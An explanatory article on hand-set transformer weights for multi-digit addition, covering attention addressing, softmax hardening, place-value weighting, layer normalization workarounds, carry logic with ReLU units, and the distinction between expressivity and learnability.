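# Hand-Set Transformer Weights for Arithmetic and What They Show About Expressivity

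## What does it mean to set a transformer's weights by hand?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or single digits), turns each one into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token that could come next. What the layers compute depends on their weights, the numbers in their matrices. These normally come from training, in which an optimizer starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with examples, and repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. But someone who knows how column addition works can also choose the weights directly and run the result with the same code that runs a trained model. Weights are *hand-set* when a person, a program or an AI agent writes them down from a known algorithm, without training.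 A *construction* is an explicit choice of architecture and weights that computes a stated function.

People designed neural networks by hand, on paper, before anyone trained one. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealized neurons that fire when enough of their inputs fire. A neuron with two inputs computes AND if its threshold is two and OR if its threshold is one. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, start from this precedent and have AI agents write the weights of transformers. The transformer dates from 2017, and hand-written ones appeared in the early 2020s, mostly as spare-time projects. In a post titled *Teaser*, a forum user called MadHatter announced hard-coded networks that translated a toy corpus of about 150 sentences from English to French and sorted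 a couple of hundred others into grammatical and ungrammatical. Leviathan (2023), in *The Art of Transformer Programming*, programmed a standard decoder to print "Hello World", look up values in a table, search, sort, and add decimal numbers. Theia Vogel, in *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, spent an evening assigning every weight of a small network modeled on GPT-2 to find out what the parts of attention do.

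### One token's path through a decoder

A toy example can show all the machinery. The models in question are decoders, so each position can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. Our example is a decoder with two tokens, a and b, and room for three positions, and it only copies the previous token. We will follow the b in the input "a b".

The network stores one vector for each token and one for each position, and it adds the two. Here the vectors have seven entries. The first three mark the position, the next two mark the token, and the last two start out empty:

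$$x_1 = (1,0,0 \mid 1,0 \mid 0,0), \qquad x_2 = (0,1,0 \mid 0,1 \mid 0,0)$$

A code with a single 1 per category is usually called *one-hot*. The b enters the *residual stream*, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to, as the sum $x_2$. Because layers add to this vector instead of overwriting it, someone setting weights by hand can reserve empty entries for each layer to fill. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for constructions, compares the result to a straight-line program, in which each variable gets its value once and every later line can read it.

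An *attention head* moves information between positions, and no other part of the network does. It has three matrices. At each position, $W_Q$ turns the residual vector into a query $q$, $W_K$ turns it into a key $k$, and $W_V$ turns it into a value $v$. The head then scores every visible position by the dot product of query and key, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

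$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query (3 in the toy). To copy the previous token, set

$$W_Q = 20\sqrt{3}\,\bigl(S \mid O\bigr), \qquad W_K = \bigl(I \mid O\bigr), \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

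where $O$ is a block of zeros, three rows by four columns, so that queries and keys ignore everything in the stream except the position. Let $W_V$ be a 7 × 7 matrix of zeros except for a 1 in row 6, column 4, and a 1 in row 7, column 5. The key is then just the position. The query is the position shifted back by one and scaled up. The value is the token, moved into the two empty entries.

For the b at position 2, the query is $20\sqrt{3}\,(1,0,0)$, which matches the key of position 1 and no other. The scores are 20 for position 1 and 0 for position 2, so position 1 gets $e^{20}/(e^{20}+1)$ of the weight, which is all but about two billionths. Its value is $(0,0,0 \mid 0,0 \mid 1,0)$. Adding that to the stream gives, almost exactly,

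$$x_2 + c_2 = (0,1,0 \mid 0,1 \mid 1,0)$$

The vector at the b now also records that an a came before it. The factor of 20 is doing real work here. With scores of 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and the "copy" would be a blend of a and b. Position 1 is an edge case: it has no predecessor and can see only itself, so it copies its own token. (The cookbook's version of this head adds a test for the first position and outputs zero there.)

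After attention comes the *feed-forward layer*, a two-layer network that acts on each position separately:

$$y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The ReLU lets the layer compute functions that no linear function can, such as the larger of two numbers, $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. The toy doesn't need this layer, so all its weights are zero and the stream passes through unchanged. Because a layer can only add to the stream, the standard way to erase a number $x$ is to rebuild it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$, and add its negative.

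Production transformers also use layer normalization, which takes the vector at each position, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift. This helps training but makes weights harder to set by hand, because it mixes entries that the builder wanted to keep separate. It would have turned the ones and zeros in Vogel's network into 1.732 and −0.577, and Vogel removed it. Leviathan kept it to stay close to the models people use. One workaround in the cookbook is to store every number next to its negative, so that the mean is always zero and normalization can only rescale the vector.

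Finally, the output matrix turns the last vector into one score per token. In the toy it reads entries 6 and 7, so the scores after "a b" are 1 for a and 0 for b. Softmax would turn these into probabilities, but *greedy* decoding just takes the highest score. The surrounding program appends the a and runs the whole network again on "a b a", where position 3 copies the b, giving "a b a b". Generating one token per run and feeding it back as input is called *autoregressive decoding*. The toy stops here because it has no vector for a fourth position.

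### Telling positions apart

Attention by itself ignores order, so everything above depended on the position vectors. Arithmetic constructions commonly supply positions in four ways. *Learned* encodings are a table with one free vector per position, and the toy's one-hot vectors are an example. *Sinusoidal* encodings are sines and cosines of the position at several fixed frequencies. *Rotary* encodings (RoPE) rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, without adding anything to the stream, so the score depends on how far apart the two are. *ALiBi* subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, this penalty shrinks the attention weights by a constant factor with each step back.

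The choice affects what counts as a small network. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, and its rules count learned position vectors towards a network's size but not fixed or sinusoidal ones. Leviathan includes his position table in his totals.

Vogel's network combines the parts to do a slightly harder task, continuing the sequence "aabaabaab…". An "a" can precede either letter, so a head that copies one token isn't enough. The vectors have eight entries: five for the position, two for the token and one for scratch work. Each query has the value 1024 at its own position and at the one before, so the two latest tokens tie for the top score and each gets half the weight. The values are +1 for "a" and −1 for "b". After "aa" the average is 1, so the next token should be "b"; after "ab" or "ba" the two values cancel to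 0, so it should be "a". A last matrix turns this average into scores of around 1024, large enough to outweigh what the residual stream still holds about the current token. The network got all 27 test predictions right. It also recovers from "bbbbb", an input the design doesn't cover, because the average is then −1, which pushes the score for "a" even higher. Predicting from five tokens of context takes the network about 4,000 arithmetic operations, while Vogel's assembly-language program for the same job has eight instructions.

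### What one working set of weights proves

*Expressivity* concerns which functions an architecture can compute for some choice of weights. Write $f_\theta$ for the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$, and $g$ for the target, say addition. The architecture can express $g$ if

$$\exists\,\theta \;\; \forall x: \; f_\theta(x) = g(x)$$

To show that an architecture can express $g$, it is enough to give a single $\theta$ and an argument that it works on every input, no matter how the weights were found or how rare they are. Showing that an architecture *cannot* express $g$ takes an argument about every $\theta$ at once, and such arguments draw on the complexity classes of theoretical computer science.

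The requirement that the weights work on every input is easy to overlook. The copying toy has only eight possible inputs of full length, so a reader can check them all. For addition, there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and the contest tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases. A perfect score is strong evidence that the adder is exact, but proving it requires working through the weights.

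*Learnability*, which some papers call *trainability*, is whether a training procedure finds such weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. It depends on the starting weights, the training examples, the measure of error, and the optimizer, none of which appear in the formula above. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) describes expressivity as necessary but not sufficient for learnability. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer can compute parity, but successful training has needed carefully staged curricula. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) calls parity expressible but extremely hard to train to high accuracy.

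A hand-built adder refutes only the claim that the architecture can't represent addition. If a trained model of the same shape can't add, the explanation must be the training. But a hand-built adder gives no reason to expect that training will find it, or anything like it. Papailiopoulos reflects this distinction in the contest by keeping two rankings. A hand-coded entry counts as proof by construction that the architecture can represent addition, "regardless of whether SGD would find it" (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method), while the trained entries show that a solution is learnable. A network that learned exact addition through training would establish both.

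Even when training succeeds, it can arrive at a different algorithm from the hand-set one. A commenter on *Teaser* had once hand-coded a network for a small grid-navigation problem, and later found that gradient descent had learned a very different solution. The hand-coded network gave competing actions almost equal values, which was enough to pick the right one, whereas the error measure in training rewarded pushing the values apart. This is one anecdote about one small network, but the mechanism is general, because training responds to the whole error measure while a hand-builder only needs the right answer to score highest. Leviathan says an optimizer would be unlikely to reach some of his own programs, and he separates the question of how a transformer *could* carry out a computation from how a particular trained model does it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey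 of the formal results, still names relating them to real trained models as a central challenge.

### One length or every length

"Transformers can add" is also ambiguous about input length. It can mean that a fixed network adds numbers of up to ten digits, or that a family of networks covers every length.

A transformer can always be built to add numbers of a fixed length, because there are finitely many inputs. Yang and colleagues show how to compute any function of $m$ bits in one feed-forward layer, using one hidden unit for each of the $2^m$ possible inputs. The same approach would add ten-digit numbers with about $10^{20}$ units, once attention had gathered the digits in one place. A ten-digit adder is therefore interesting for its size and for using an algorithm instead of a lookup table.

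For a family, the question is what may change as the inputs grow. If each length can have its own unrelated network, the notion becomes too generous. Number all computer programs, and let the network for inputs of length $n$ output a constant yes if program $n$ eventually halts and a constant no otherwise. Such a family exists, and it "solves" a problem that no computer can solve. Yang and colleagues therefore ask authors to state how weights, position encodings and precision depend on length, and how hard that dependence is to compute. At the strict end are the families that *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) calls fully uniform, which use identical parameters at every length. (The paper makes no claim that training would find them.)

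The copying head shows what the stricter demand costs. With one-hot positions, the vectors need a new entry for every additional position. The stray weight grows too: each wrong position gets a sliver of attention, and with a score gap of 20 and a billion positions, the slivers together outweigh the right one. A better design stores the numbers $j$ and $j^2$ at position $j$ and sets the score to

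$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \bigl(j-(i-1)\bigr)^2$$

which peaks at $j = i-1$ for every $i$ and falls off ever faster on either side. Scaled up by a constant, it copies the previous token at any length with the same few weights. The price is precision, because the network now has to store numbers as large as $j^2$ without rounding them together.

Learned position tables also have a problem with length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out that training can't teach a model the vector for a position that never occurs in its data. Someone setting weights by hand can fill in as many rows as the task needs, but the table is still finite. The adders in the contest only have to handle inputs up to 9,999,999,999, so a winning entry proves only that its architecture can add numbers of up to ten digits. A claim about addition at every length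 needs a separate construction.

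## How can attention read digits and weigh them by place value?

Column addition combines digits that lie far apart in the input. Suppose each number is written units digit first and padded with zeros to ten digits, so that 47 + 85 becomes "7400000000+5800000000=". Counting positions from 0, the units digits are at 0 and 11, the tens digits at 1 and 12, and the equals sign at 21. The network predicts the first digit of the answer at position 21, so an attention head there must attend to positions 11 and 0, which are 10 and 21 steps back. At position 22, it must attend to positions 12 and 1, which are again 10 and 21 steps back.

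### Finding the matching digits

A position code with period 11 finds both digits at once. Give position $j$ a point on a circle with 11 stops:

$$p_j = (\cos \omega j,\; \sin \omega j), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{11}$$

Matching digits are 11 positions apart, so they get the same point. Let the key be $p_j$, and let the query matrix turn $p_i$ back by ten stops and multiply it by a constant $\lambda$. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt d$, the score is

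$$s_{ij} = \lambda \cos\bigl(\omega(i - j - 10)\bigr)$$

This peaks at 10 and 21 steps back. The next peak, 32 steps back, would fall before the start of the sequence even at the last output digit. The two digits tie, so each gets half the weight and the head outputs their average. For the units digits of 47 and 85, the average is (7 + 5)/2 = 6, and doubling it gives 12. The digit order matters because, with the highest digit first, the matching digits would be 11 and 22 steps back, and a code of period 11 would also match at distance 0. The head would then mix in the token at its own position.

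The same trick works for other layouts if the period equals the distance between matching digits. Several adders in Papailiopoulos's contest use period 19, which suits ten digits followed by nine filler tokens. This addressing takes very few weights, because a rotation in the plane has only one free angle and the contest doesn't count fixed sinusoidal codes. Two entries, with 50 and 66 parameters, combine a period-11 code with queries defined by two angles. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a five-parameter adder with two heads keyed on a period-11 code.

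Leviathan also addresses digits by rotation, but he gives each position its own point on the circle. He found that with these codes, one head couldn't split its attention evenly between the two digits of a column in multi-digit numbers, so his adder uses a separate head for every digit. He left a version with fewer heads as an exercise for readers, hinting that they try codes that are not unique. One solution is a code that repeats every 11 positions.

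Rotary encoding can give the same score. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines it as rotating each pair of entries in a query or key at its own frequency. If, before rotation, every key is (1, 0) and every query is the point ten stops back, a single frequency reproduces the cosine above.

Fixed distances don't suit every algorithm. Leviathan's adder recomputes the whole sum for each output digit, so the distance to any input digit grows by one with every step. Each of his queries therefore contains the code of one fixed input position, whatever the current position.

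A network may also have to look up a position whose index it has just computed. The quadratic keys from the copying example work here too. With query $(q, 1)$ and key $(2j, -j^2)$, the score $2qj - j^2$ peaks at $j = q$. For $q = 7$, positions 6, 7 and 8 score 48, 49 and 48. If a small error in an earlier step gives $q = 7.3$, position 7 still scores highest, with 53.2 against 52.8 for position 8, so the head selects the nearest stored index, but the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

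### Making softmax pick a winner

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight. If the best score beats all others by at least $\gamma$, each wrong position gets at most $e^{-\gamma}$, so in a sequence of $n$ positions the wrong ones together get less than $ne^{-\gamma}$. The bound in Yang and colleagues is $2ne^{-\gamma}$ because it also counts the weight that the right position loses. Multiplying the queries by a constant greater than 1 widens the gap by the same factor, so the weight on the wrong positions falls exponentially as the constant grows. People who build these networks call this *hardening*.

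On the circle with 11 stops, a neighbor of the right position scores $0.841\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, that is 15.9 below the right position's score, so each wrong position gets an attention weight of at most about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. With 19 stops, the neighbors are closer and the gap is only $0.054\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be about three times as large for attention to be equally sharp.

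The gap that a head needs depends on what it reads. To recover a single bit, Yang and colleagues ask for a gap of $\ln 8N$ with $N$ positions, which keeps the error below a quarter. For 32 positions that is about 5.5. Place value is far more demanding. If a head reads the billions digit and a later step multiplies the result by $10^9$, the leakage gets multiplied too. Keeping the error below one half with 31 wrong positions, each holding a digit of up to 9, requires

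$$9 \cdot 10^9 \cdot 31 \cdot e^{-\gamma} < 0.5$$

and so a gap of about 27.

Leviathan mostly avoids these calculations by multiplying attention scores by 1,000,000. That is safe when one position should get all the weight, but it can break a tie. Near a million, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can leave two scores that should be equal one step apart, and the weights become 0.516 and 0.484 instead of 0.5 each. The digits 9 and 0 would then sum to 9.28, which still rounds to 9. At a scale of 100 million, the step is 8, and a single rounding error gives one digit nearly all the weight.

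Hardening also compensates for position codes that are too similar at neighboring positions. The original transformer's sinusoidal codes have this problem because they use many slow frequencies. Leviathan calculated that with 64 positions and 128-entry codes, a head looking for one position without extra scaling would put only about 77% of its weight there. With randomly chosen frequencies, codes of around ten entries were enough to pass 99% for 256 positions. He adds that giving some weight to nearby positions may be useful in language, where a word's neighbors often matter too.

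A constant scale is enough for a fixed format like this one, but it eventually fails for inputs of unlimited length, as it did for the copying head. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) lists ways to fix this: scaling that depends on the input length, rounding, position codes without an upper bound, or layer normalization that can magnify arbitrarily small differences. Without any of these, the margin between a yes and a no must shrink as inputs grow.

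### Powers of ten as attention weights

So far the head has picked digits and treated them equally. It can also read a whole number at once if the scores are logarithms of the place values. Take the digits of 478 and give them the scores $\ln 100$, $\ln 10$ and $0$. Softmax exponentiates these to 100, 10 and 1 and divides by their sum:

$$\frac{100}{111}\cdot 4 + \frac{10}{111}\cdot 7 + \frac{1}{111}\cdot 8 = \frac{478}{111} \approx 4.31$$

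A factor of 111, placed in the value matrix or in any later weight, restores 478. For ten digits the factor is 1,111,111,111.

ALiBi's distance penalty supplies such scores with almost no extra work. With a slope of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$, each step back divides the attention weight by ten. If the number is written from lowest digit to highest and the head attends from the position right after it, the highest digit is nearest and gets the most weight, as place value requires.

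With the highest digit first, the decay weights the digits in the wrong order. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, an essay about a hand-coded contest entry, instead applies the decay to markers. The start token, the plus sign and the equals sign carry special values, and a head at each later position reads them with a weight that falls tenfold per step. Up to a common constant, the first digit after a marker therefore receives a scale of 0.1, the second 0.01, and so on, which matches the order of their place values. The markers are 11 positions apart, so at each new marker the previous one's weight has fallen by a factor of $10^{11}$ and the scale has practically reset. A gated feed-forward layer then multiplies each digit by its scale. In the accompanying code, *TinyAdder*, only two of the first layer's five heads do anything, and the second layer has a single head that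 averages all positions equally.

Leviathan puts the powers of ten in the value matrices instead. Each of his heads reads one digit and multiplies it by 1, 10 or 100, and the residual stream adds up the results. Adding two three-digit numbers this way takes six heads, and two ten-digit numbers would take twenty, whereas a decaying score needs one head and one slope. But errors in a slope get multiplied by the distance and then exponentiated. Storing $\ln 10$ as a 32-bit number can introduce an error of about $10^{-7}$. In the billions column, nine columns up, the score is then off by $9 \times 10^{-7}$, which changes the value of a 9 there by about 8,000. Papailiopoulos accordingly lists the 36-parameter adder with slope $\ln 10$ as running in 64-bit arithmetic.

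### Getting a sum out of an average

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head can only return an average of its values, and an average of digits can't exceed 9. Addition requires a sum, so the example multiplies the average by 111 to recover it. This factor is a known constant when the head reads a fixed set of digits, but it is harder to supply when the head averages over all tokens so far, because each output token adds another position.

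In that case a second head can measure the input's length. It gives every position the same score and averages a stored value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. The result is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of visible positions. Multiplying by $N$ to turn an average back into a sum would still be awkward, but the network can compare the average with numbers that are also divided by $N$. Suppose the stream holds a start token followed by the contributions 400, 70 and 8. The average is 478/4 = 119.5, which lies between 400/4 = 100 and 500/4 = 125, so the leading digit is 4. Both sides of the comparison shrink by the same factor as $N$ grows, so the answer stays the same. The essay's adder scales its candidate digits this way.

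An *attention sink* attacks the denominator directly. A sink is a position with a high score and a zero value, so it takes up weight and adds nothing to the output. Add one with score $\ln 889$ to the three digits of 478. The exponentials now sum to 889 + 111 = 1000, the digits get weights 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the head returns 0.478. This sink is tuned to exactly three digits, but a much larger one needs no tuning. With a sink of score $S$ that dwarfs everything else,

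$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{S} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} \;\approx\; e^{-S} \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j$$

which is a true weighted sum times a known constant. Papailiopoulos lists a 33-parameter adder with "e^80 softmax anchoring", which is probably a sink of this kind. Since $e^{80}$ is about $5.5 \times 10^{34}$ and the place values of ten digits add up to only about $10^9$, the denominator would be constant to far more places than a 64-bit number can hold.

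The essay's adder builds the sink into the softmax function itself, by adding 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The extra 1 acts like an invisible token with score 0 and value 0, since $e^0 = 1$. The marker's decay depends on this term staying fixed. Under ordinary softmax, the marker's weight is relative to the other visible tokens, whose scores decay too, so the result isn't a power of ten. The scores also have to be low. If a lone marker starts at score 0, its weights over the first three positions are 0.5, 0.091 and 0.0099, which fall by factors of 5.5 and 9.2 instead of 10. The essay adds a bias of −30, which makes all the exponentials tiny next to the 1, so the decay is exponential to about 13 digits of precision. The extra 1 also turns $1/N$ into $1/(N+1)$, but this affects the running average and the candidates alike, so it cancels.

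### Getting digits through layer normalization

All of this assumes that the head can read a digit's value from the residual stream. Most current transformers apply layer normalization before attention, which can erase that value. For example, if the digit 7 is stored as (7, 0, 0) and the digit 2 as (2, 0, 0), normalization turns both into (1.414, −0.707, −0.707).

Leviathan adds padding coordinates chosen so that normalization has nothing to do. A vector passes through unchanged if its entries sum to zero and their squares sum to the number of entries, $k$. So he stores a value $x$ as $(x, a, -x-a)$, where the last entry takes care of the sum, and solves for $a$:

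$$x^2 + a^2 + (x+a)^2 = k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{-x \pm \sqrt{2k - 3x^2}}{2}$$

The square root is real only if $k \ge \tfrac32 x^2$, where $x is the stored value and $k$ is the number of entries in the vector. Storing 1,000 would take 1.5 million entries, so the construction scales the digits down. With three entries and a scale of 1/100, the digit 7 becomes (0.07, 1.188, −1.258), which normalization leaves unchanged. The attention head scales the 0.07 back up when it reads it. The head's output is added to the stream without another normalization, so the place-value sum is preserved.

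Filling empty workspace with zeros would change the variance, so Leviathan fills a spare block of $d$ entries with $\sqrt{d-1}$ followed by copies of $-1/\sqrt{d-1}$. For five entries, that gives (2, −½, −½, −½, −½). The whole vector meets the two conditions if every block does, so the builder can design each block separately. Storing each number next to its negative is simpler but doesn't prevent the rescaling.

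Once the sum has arrived, the old padding at that position has to be removed. Leviathan's *cleanup head* attends only to its own position, copies the unwanted entries and writes them back with a minus sign, so they cancel in the residual stream. His multi-digit adder has one such head, which erases just two padding entries. He also describes a "messy" cleanup that needs no separate head. It multiplies the new result by a huge constant, so the next normalization shrinks the old contents to almost nothing.

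The sum still has to pass through normalization before the feed-forward layer, so Leviathan stores a constant 1 beside each digit. After cleanup, the four token entries hold the sum $S$, the 1 and two zeros. Normalization changes all four, but different sums now give different vectors, whereas (7, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) gave the same one. The spacing between these vectors is uneven. In the single-digit version, the first entry differs by 1.58 between sums of 0 and 1, but by only 0.0003 between sums of 17 and 18. For three-digit numbers, Leviathan reports a smallest separation of about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$, which the feed-forward layer has to distinguish.

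Normalization can also help, because it removes any common factor from a vector, including an unwanted $1/N$. Yang and colleagues describe a *layer-norm hash*, which stores an integer $x$ as the normalized version of $(x, 1, -x, -1)$. Normalizing $(x/N, 1/N, -x/N, -1/N)$ gives the same result, so a network that has only averages can still recover an exact code for $x$ and use it as an address. The weakness is that scores for nearby numbers are close. When the network looks up 9, the score for 10 is only 0.00024 lower than the score for 9, whereas quadratic keys give a gap of 1. The layer-norm gap shrinks further for larger numbers. The method also needs a normalization that acts on just four chosen entries, which standard transformers don't have.

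### Which of these devices are ordinary?

*When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) calls rotary encoding the default way to supply positions now, and Yang and colleagues call normalizing before each layer the current standard. The builders use both in unusual ways. Ordinary language models rotate by a range of frequencies, none of which matches the spacing of a particular input format, and their training doesn't multiply queries by a million. ALiBi is a published method that has lost ground to rotary encoding. Its standard slopes for eight heads run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so even the steepest reduces a weight by only about 40% per step, compared with 90% for a slope of $\ln 10$.

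Trained language models often put much of a head's attention on the first token, which acts as a sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, get a similar effect from a learned extra term in each head's softmax denominator. Hand-set weights use a sink for a more specialized purpose, turning an average into an exact decimal sum. Unbounded quadratic position codes and Leviathan's hand-solved padding, by contrast, are devices for constructions and proofs.

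*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* requires that someone who opened the model file would still recognize a transformer. By that test, the paper accepts ALiBi on a single head and layers of different widths, but rejects producing powers of ten by applying rotary encoding to the values, since almost nobody does that. It also accepts 64-bit numbers, while conceding that effectively nobody trains in that precision. The adder needs them because it keeps an 11-digit sum in a single entry of the stream, and a 32-bit number holds only about seven digits.

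## How can a feed-forward layer compute a digit and a carry?

After attention adds up a column, the residual stream holds a sum such as 7 + 8 = 15, and the network has to output a 5 and carry a 1. As the sum increases from 0 to 19, the output digit rises to 9, drops back to 0 and rises again, which no linear function can do. The feed-forward layer's ReLU units are the natural way to provide the nonlinearity, though attention can also provide it, with drawbacks.

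### Can attention do it alone?

Leviathan's programs for looking up, searching and sorting use only attention. Addition was the first that needed more, and he tries to prove that it had to be. Suppose one head reads the digit $i$ and another reads the digit $j$. Each head contributes a vector that depends only on its own digit, so the layer outputs $x_i + y_j$. If the output must be the same vector $v_{i+j}$ for every pair with the same sum, then raising either digit by 1 must always add the same vector, which gives

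$$v_k = v_0 + k\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

The outputs are equally spaced along a line. Addition mod 10 requires $v_{10} = v_0$, so the spacing is zero and all ten digits get the same vector.

He then relaxes the requirement and lets the 19 sums from 0 to 18 keep separate vectors, hoping that the output matrix can distinguish them. Along a line, any token's score is a linear function of $k$, so it peaks at one end. No token's score can peak at 7, and he concludes that no linear readout can select the middle sums.

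That last step is too strong. Decoding compares the scores of different tokens at one sum, whereas his test compares one token's score at different sums. The two tests agree if the network scores each token by its dot product with the same vectors that the layer outputs. With a free output matrix, however, every point on the line can have its own token score highest, as the nearest-digit readout below shows.

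The conclusion about addition mod 10 does hold for every linear readout, and two digits are enough to prove it. The sums 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 end in 5. Let $D(i,j)$ be the score of the token "0" minus the score of the token "5". It is a term for the first digit plus a term for the second, so

$$D(0,0) + D(5,5) = D(0,5) + D(5,0)$$

But correct answers require the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative.

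Leviathan's proof omits the residual connection, and he lists the case that includes it as an exercise he hasn't solved. Including it doesn't affect the argument with 0 and 5, because it only adds a vector that depends on the token at the output position. That token is either the second digit or an equals sign, so $D$ still splits into two terms.

The real gap is the assumption that each head simply reads a digit. A head's attention weights can themselves depend on the digits, and then its output is a ratio of two sums, which is not linear. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, show exactly how far this goes for bits: without a feed-forward layer, $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$. For two bits, parity is addition mod 2. Let $c$ be the number of ones. Their construction sets the scores so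 that one head's softmax denominator is $c+1$ and the other's is $c+2$. With suitable values, the heads together output

$$13 + \frac{36}{c+1} - \frac{96}{c+2}$$

which is 1, −1 and 1 for $c = 0, 1, 2$. The sign gives the answer. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) describes a two-head solution as an AND gate beside an OR gate, and extends the idea to $n$ bits.

The proof of impossibility extends the argument about $D$. After multiplying out the denominators, every term is a product of $k$ factors that each depend on at most one bit. Each term is therefore missing at least one of the $k+1$ bits, so the terms cancel when summed over all inputs with alternating signs. Neither wider vectors nor higher precision helps. Restricting the digits to 0 and 5 turns addition mod 10 into the two-bit problem, so a single head reading from the equals sign can't add digits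 mod 10, even with digit-dependent weights.

More attention heads can compute more functions, but they are an inefficient way to do it. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need nearly that many. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, use an unusual mask to convert a feed-forward layer with $\ell$ hidden units into $\ell$ attention heads, so each head replaces a unit that needs only one ReLU.

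### A carry from two hinges

A *hinge* is one ReLU unit, $\max(0, x - t)$, which is zero below the threshold $t$ and linear above it. For a column sum $s$, two of them give the carry:

$$\text{carry}(s) = \max(0, s-9) - \max(0, s-10)$$

For whole numbers up to 9, both terms are zero. From 10 on, the first is always ahead of the second by exactly 1. The digit is then

$$\text{digit}(s) = s - 10 \cdot \text{carry}(s)$$

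The sum $s$ is already in the residual stream, so the layer only has to add −10 times the carry to that entry to get the digit. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) counts three ReLU units for the digit and two more for the carry, in a network that uses short convolutions instead of attention. The carry can reuse two of the digit's three units, and in a transformer the residual connection can replace the third.

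The result is still a number, and the network needs a score for each of the ten digit tokens. The *nearest-digit readout*, which contest entries call parabolic decoding, gives the token for digit $d$ the score

$$2dx - d^2$$

This is the quadratic-key trick from the attention layer, applied to tokens instead of positions, so the digit closest to $x$ scores highest. The formula contains a square but is linear in $x$, so an output matrix can compute it from two entries of the stream, one holding $x$ and the other a constant 1.

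For 7 + 8 with a carry of 1 from the column to the right, the sum is $s = 16$. The hinges give 7 and 6, so the carry is 7 − 6 = 1 and the digit is 16 − 10 = 6. The tokens 5, 6 and 7 score 35, 36 and 35, so the network prints 6. Two digits and an incoming carry add up to at most 19, so the outgoing carry is never more than 1.

The readout tolerates any error in $x$ below one half, but the hinges are more delicate. If softmax leakage turns a sum of 9 into 9.1, the carry comes out as 0.1 and the digit as 9.1 − 1 = 8.1, so the network prints 8. The cure is to put the ramp in the middle of the gap between 9 and 10 and make it steeper:

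$$2\max(0, s - 9.25) - 2\max(0, s - 9.75)$$

This is flat within 0.25 of every whole number. Smooth activation functions also work. Papailiopoulos lists several entries that are built on the Qwen3 language-model architecture and use $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ in their carry logic. SiLU differs from ReLU by at most 0.28, so multiplying its input by 100 and dividing its output by 100 gives a hinge accurate to 0.003.

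*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* picks the digit $d$ for which $d + \tfrac12$ is closest to the input value $x$. For each candidate digit, two ReLU units compute $-|x - (d + \tfrac12)|$, which is used directly as the score. The $\tfrac12$ is needed because this adder prints the highest digit first. With 478 left to print, for example, the hundreds digit has to come from 4.78, which is closer to 5 than to 4 but closer to 4.5 than to 5.5. The last digit is an exception, since an exact 8 is equally far from 7.5 and 8.5 and has to be rounded up.

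### Storing every answer

Leviathan doesn't use the carry formula at all. He has the feed-forward layer memorize the answer for each possible sum. Three ReLU units make a *spike*:

$$\max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1)$$

The spike is 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 for $x \le -1$ and $x \ge 1$. The builder places a spike at each possible input, narrow enough to be 0 at every other input, and uses the second matrix to assign a vector to each spike. When the input is 15, only the spike at 15 is active, so the layer outputs that spike's vector, which here represents the digit 5. A layer can therefore represent any function on a finite set of numbers $S$ with at most $3|S|$ hidden units.

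His adder for two single digits mod 10 has 19 possible sums, so it uses 57 hidden units. The feed-forward layer holds 517 of the network's 629 parameters.

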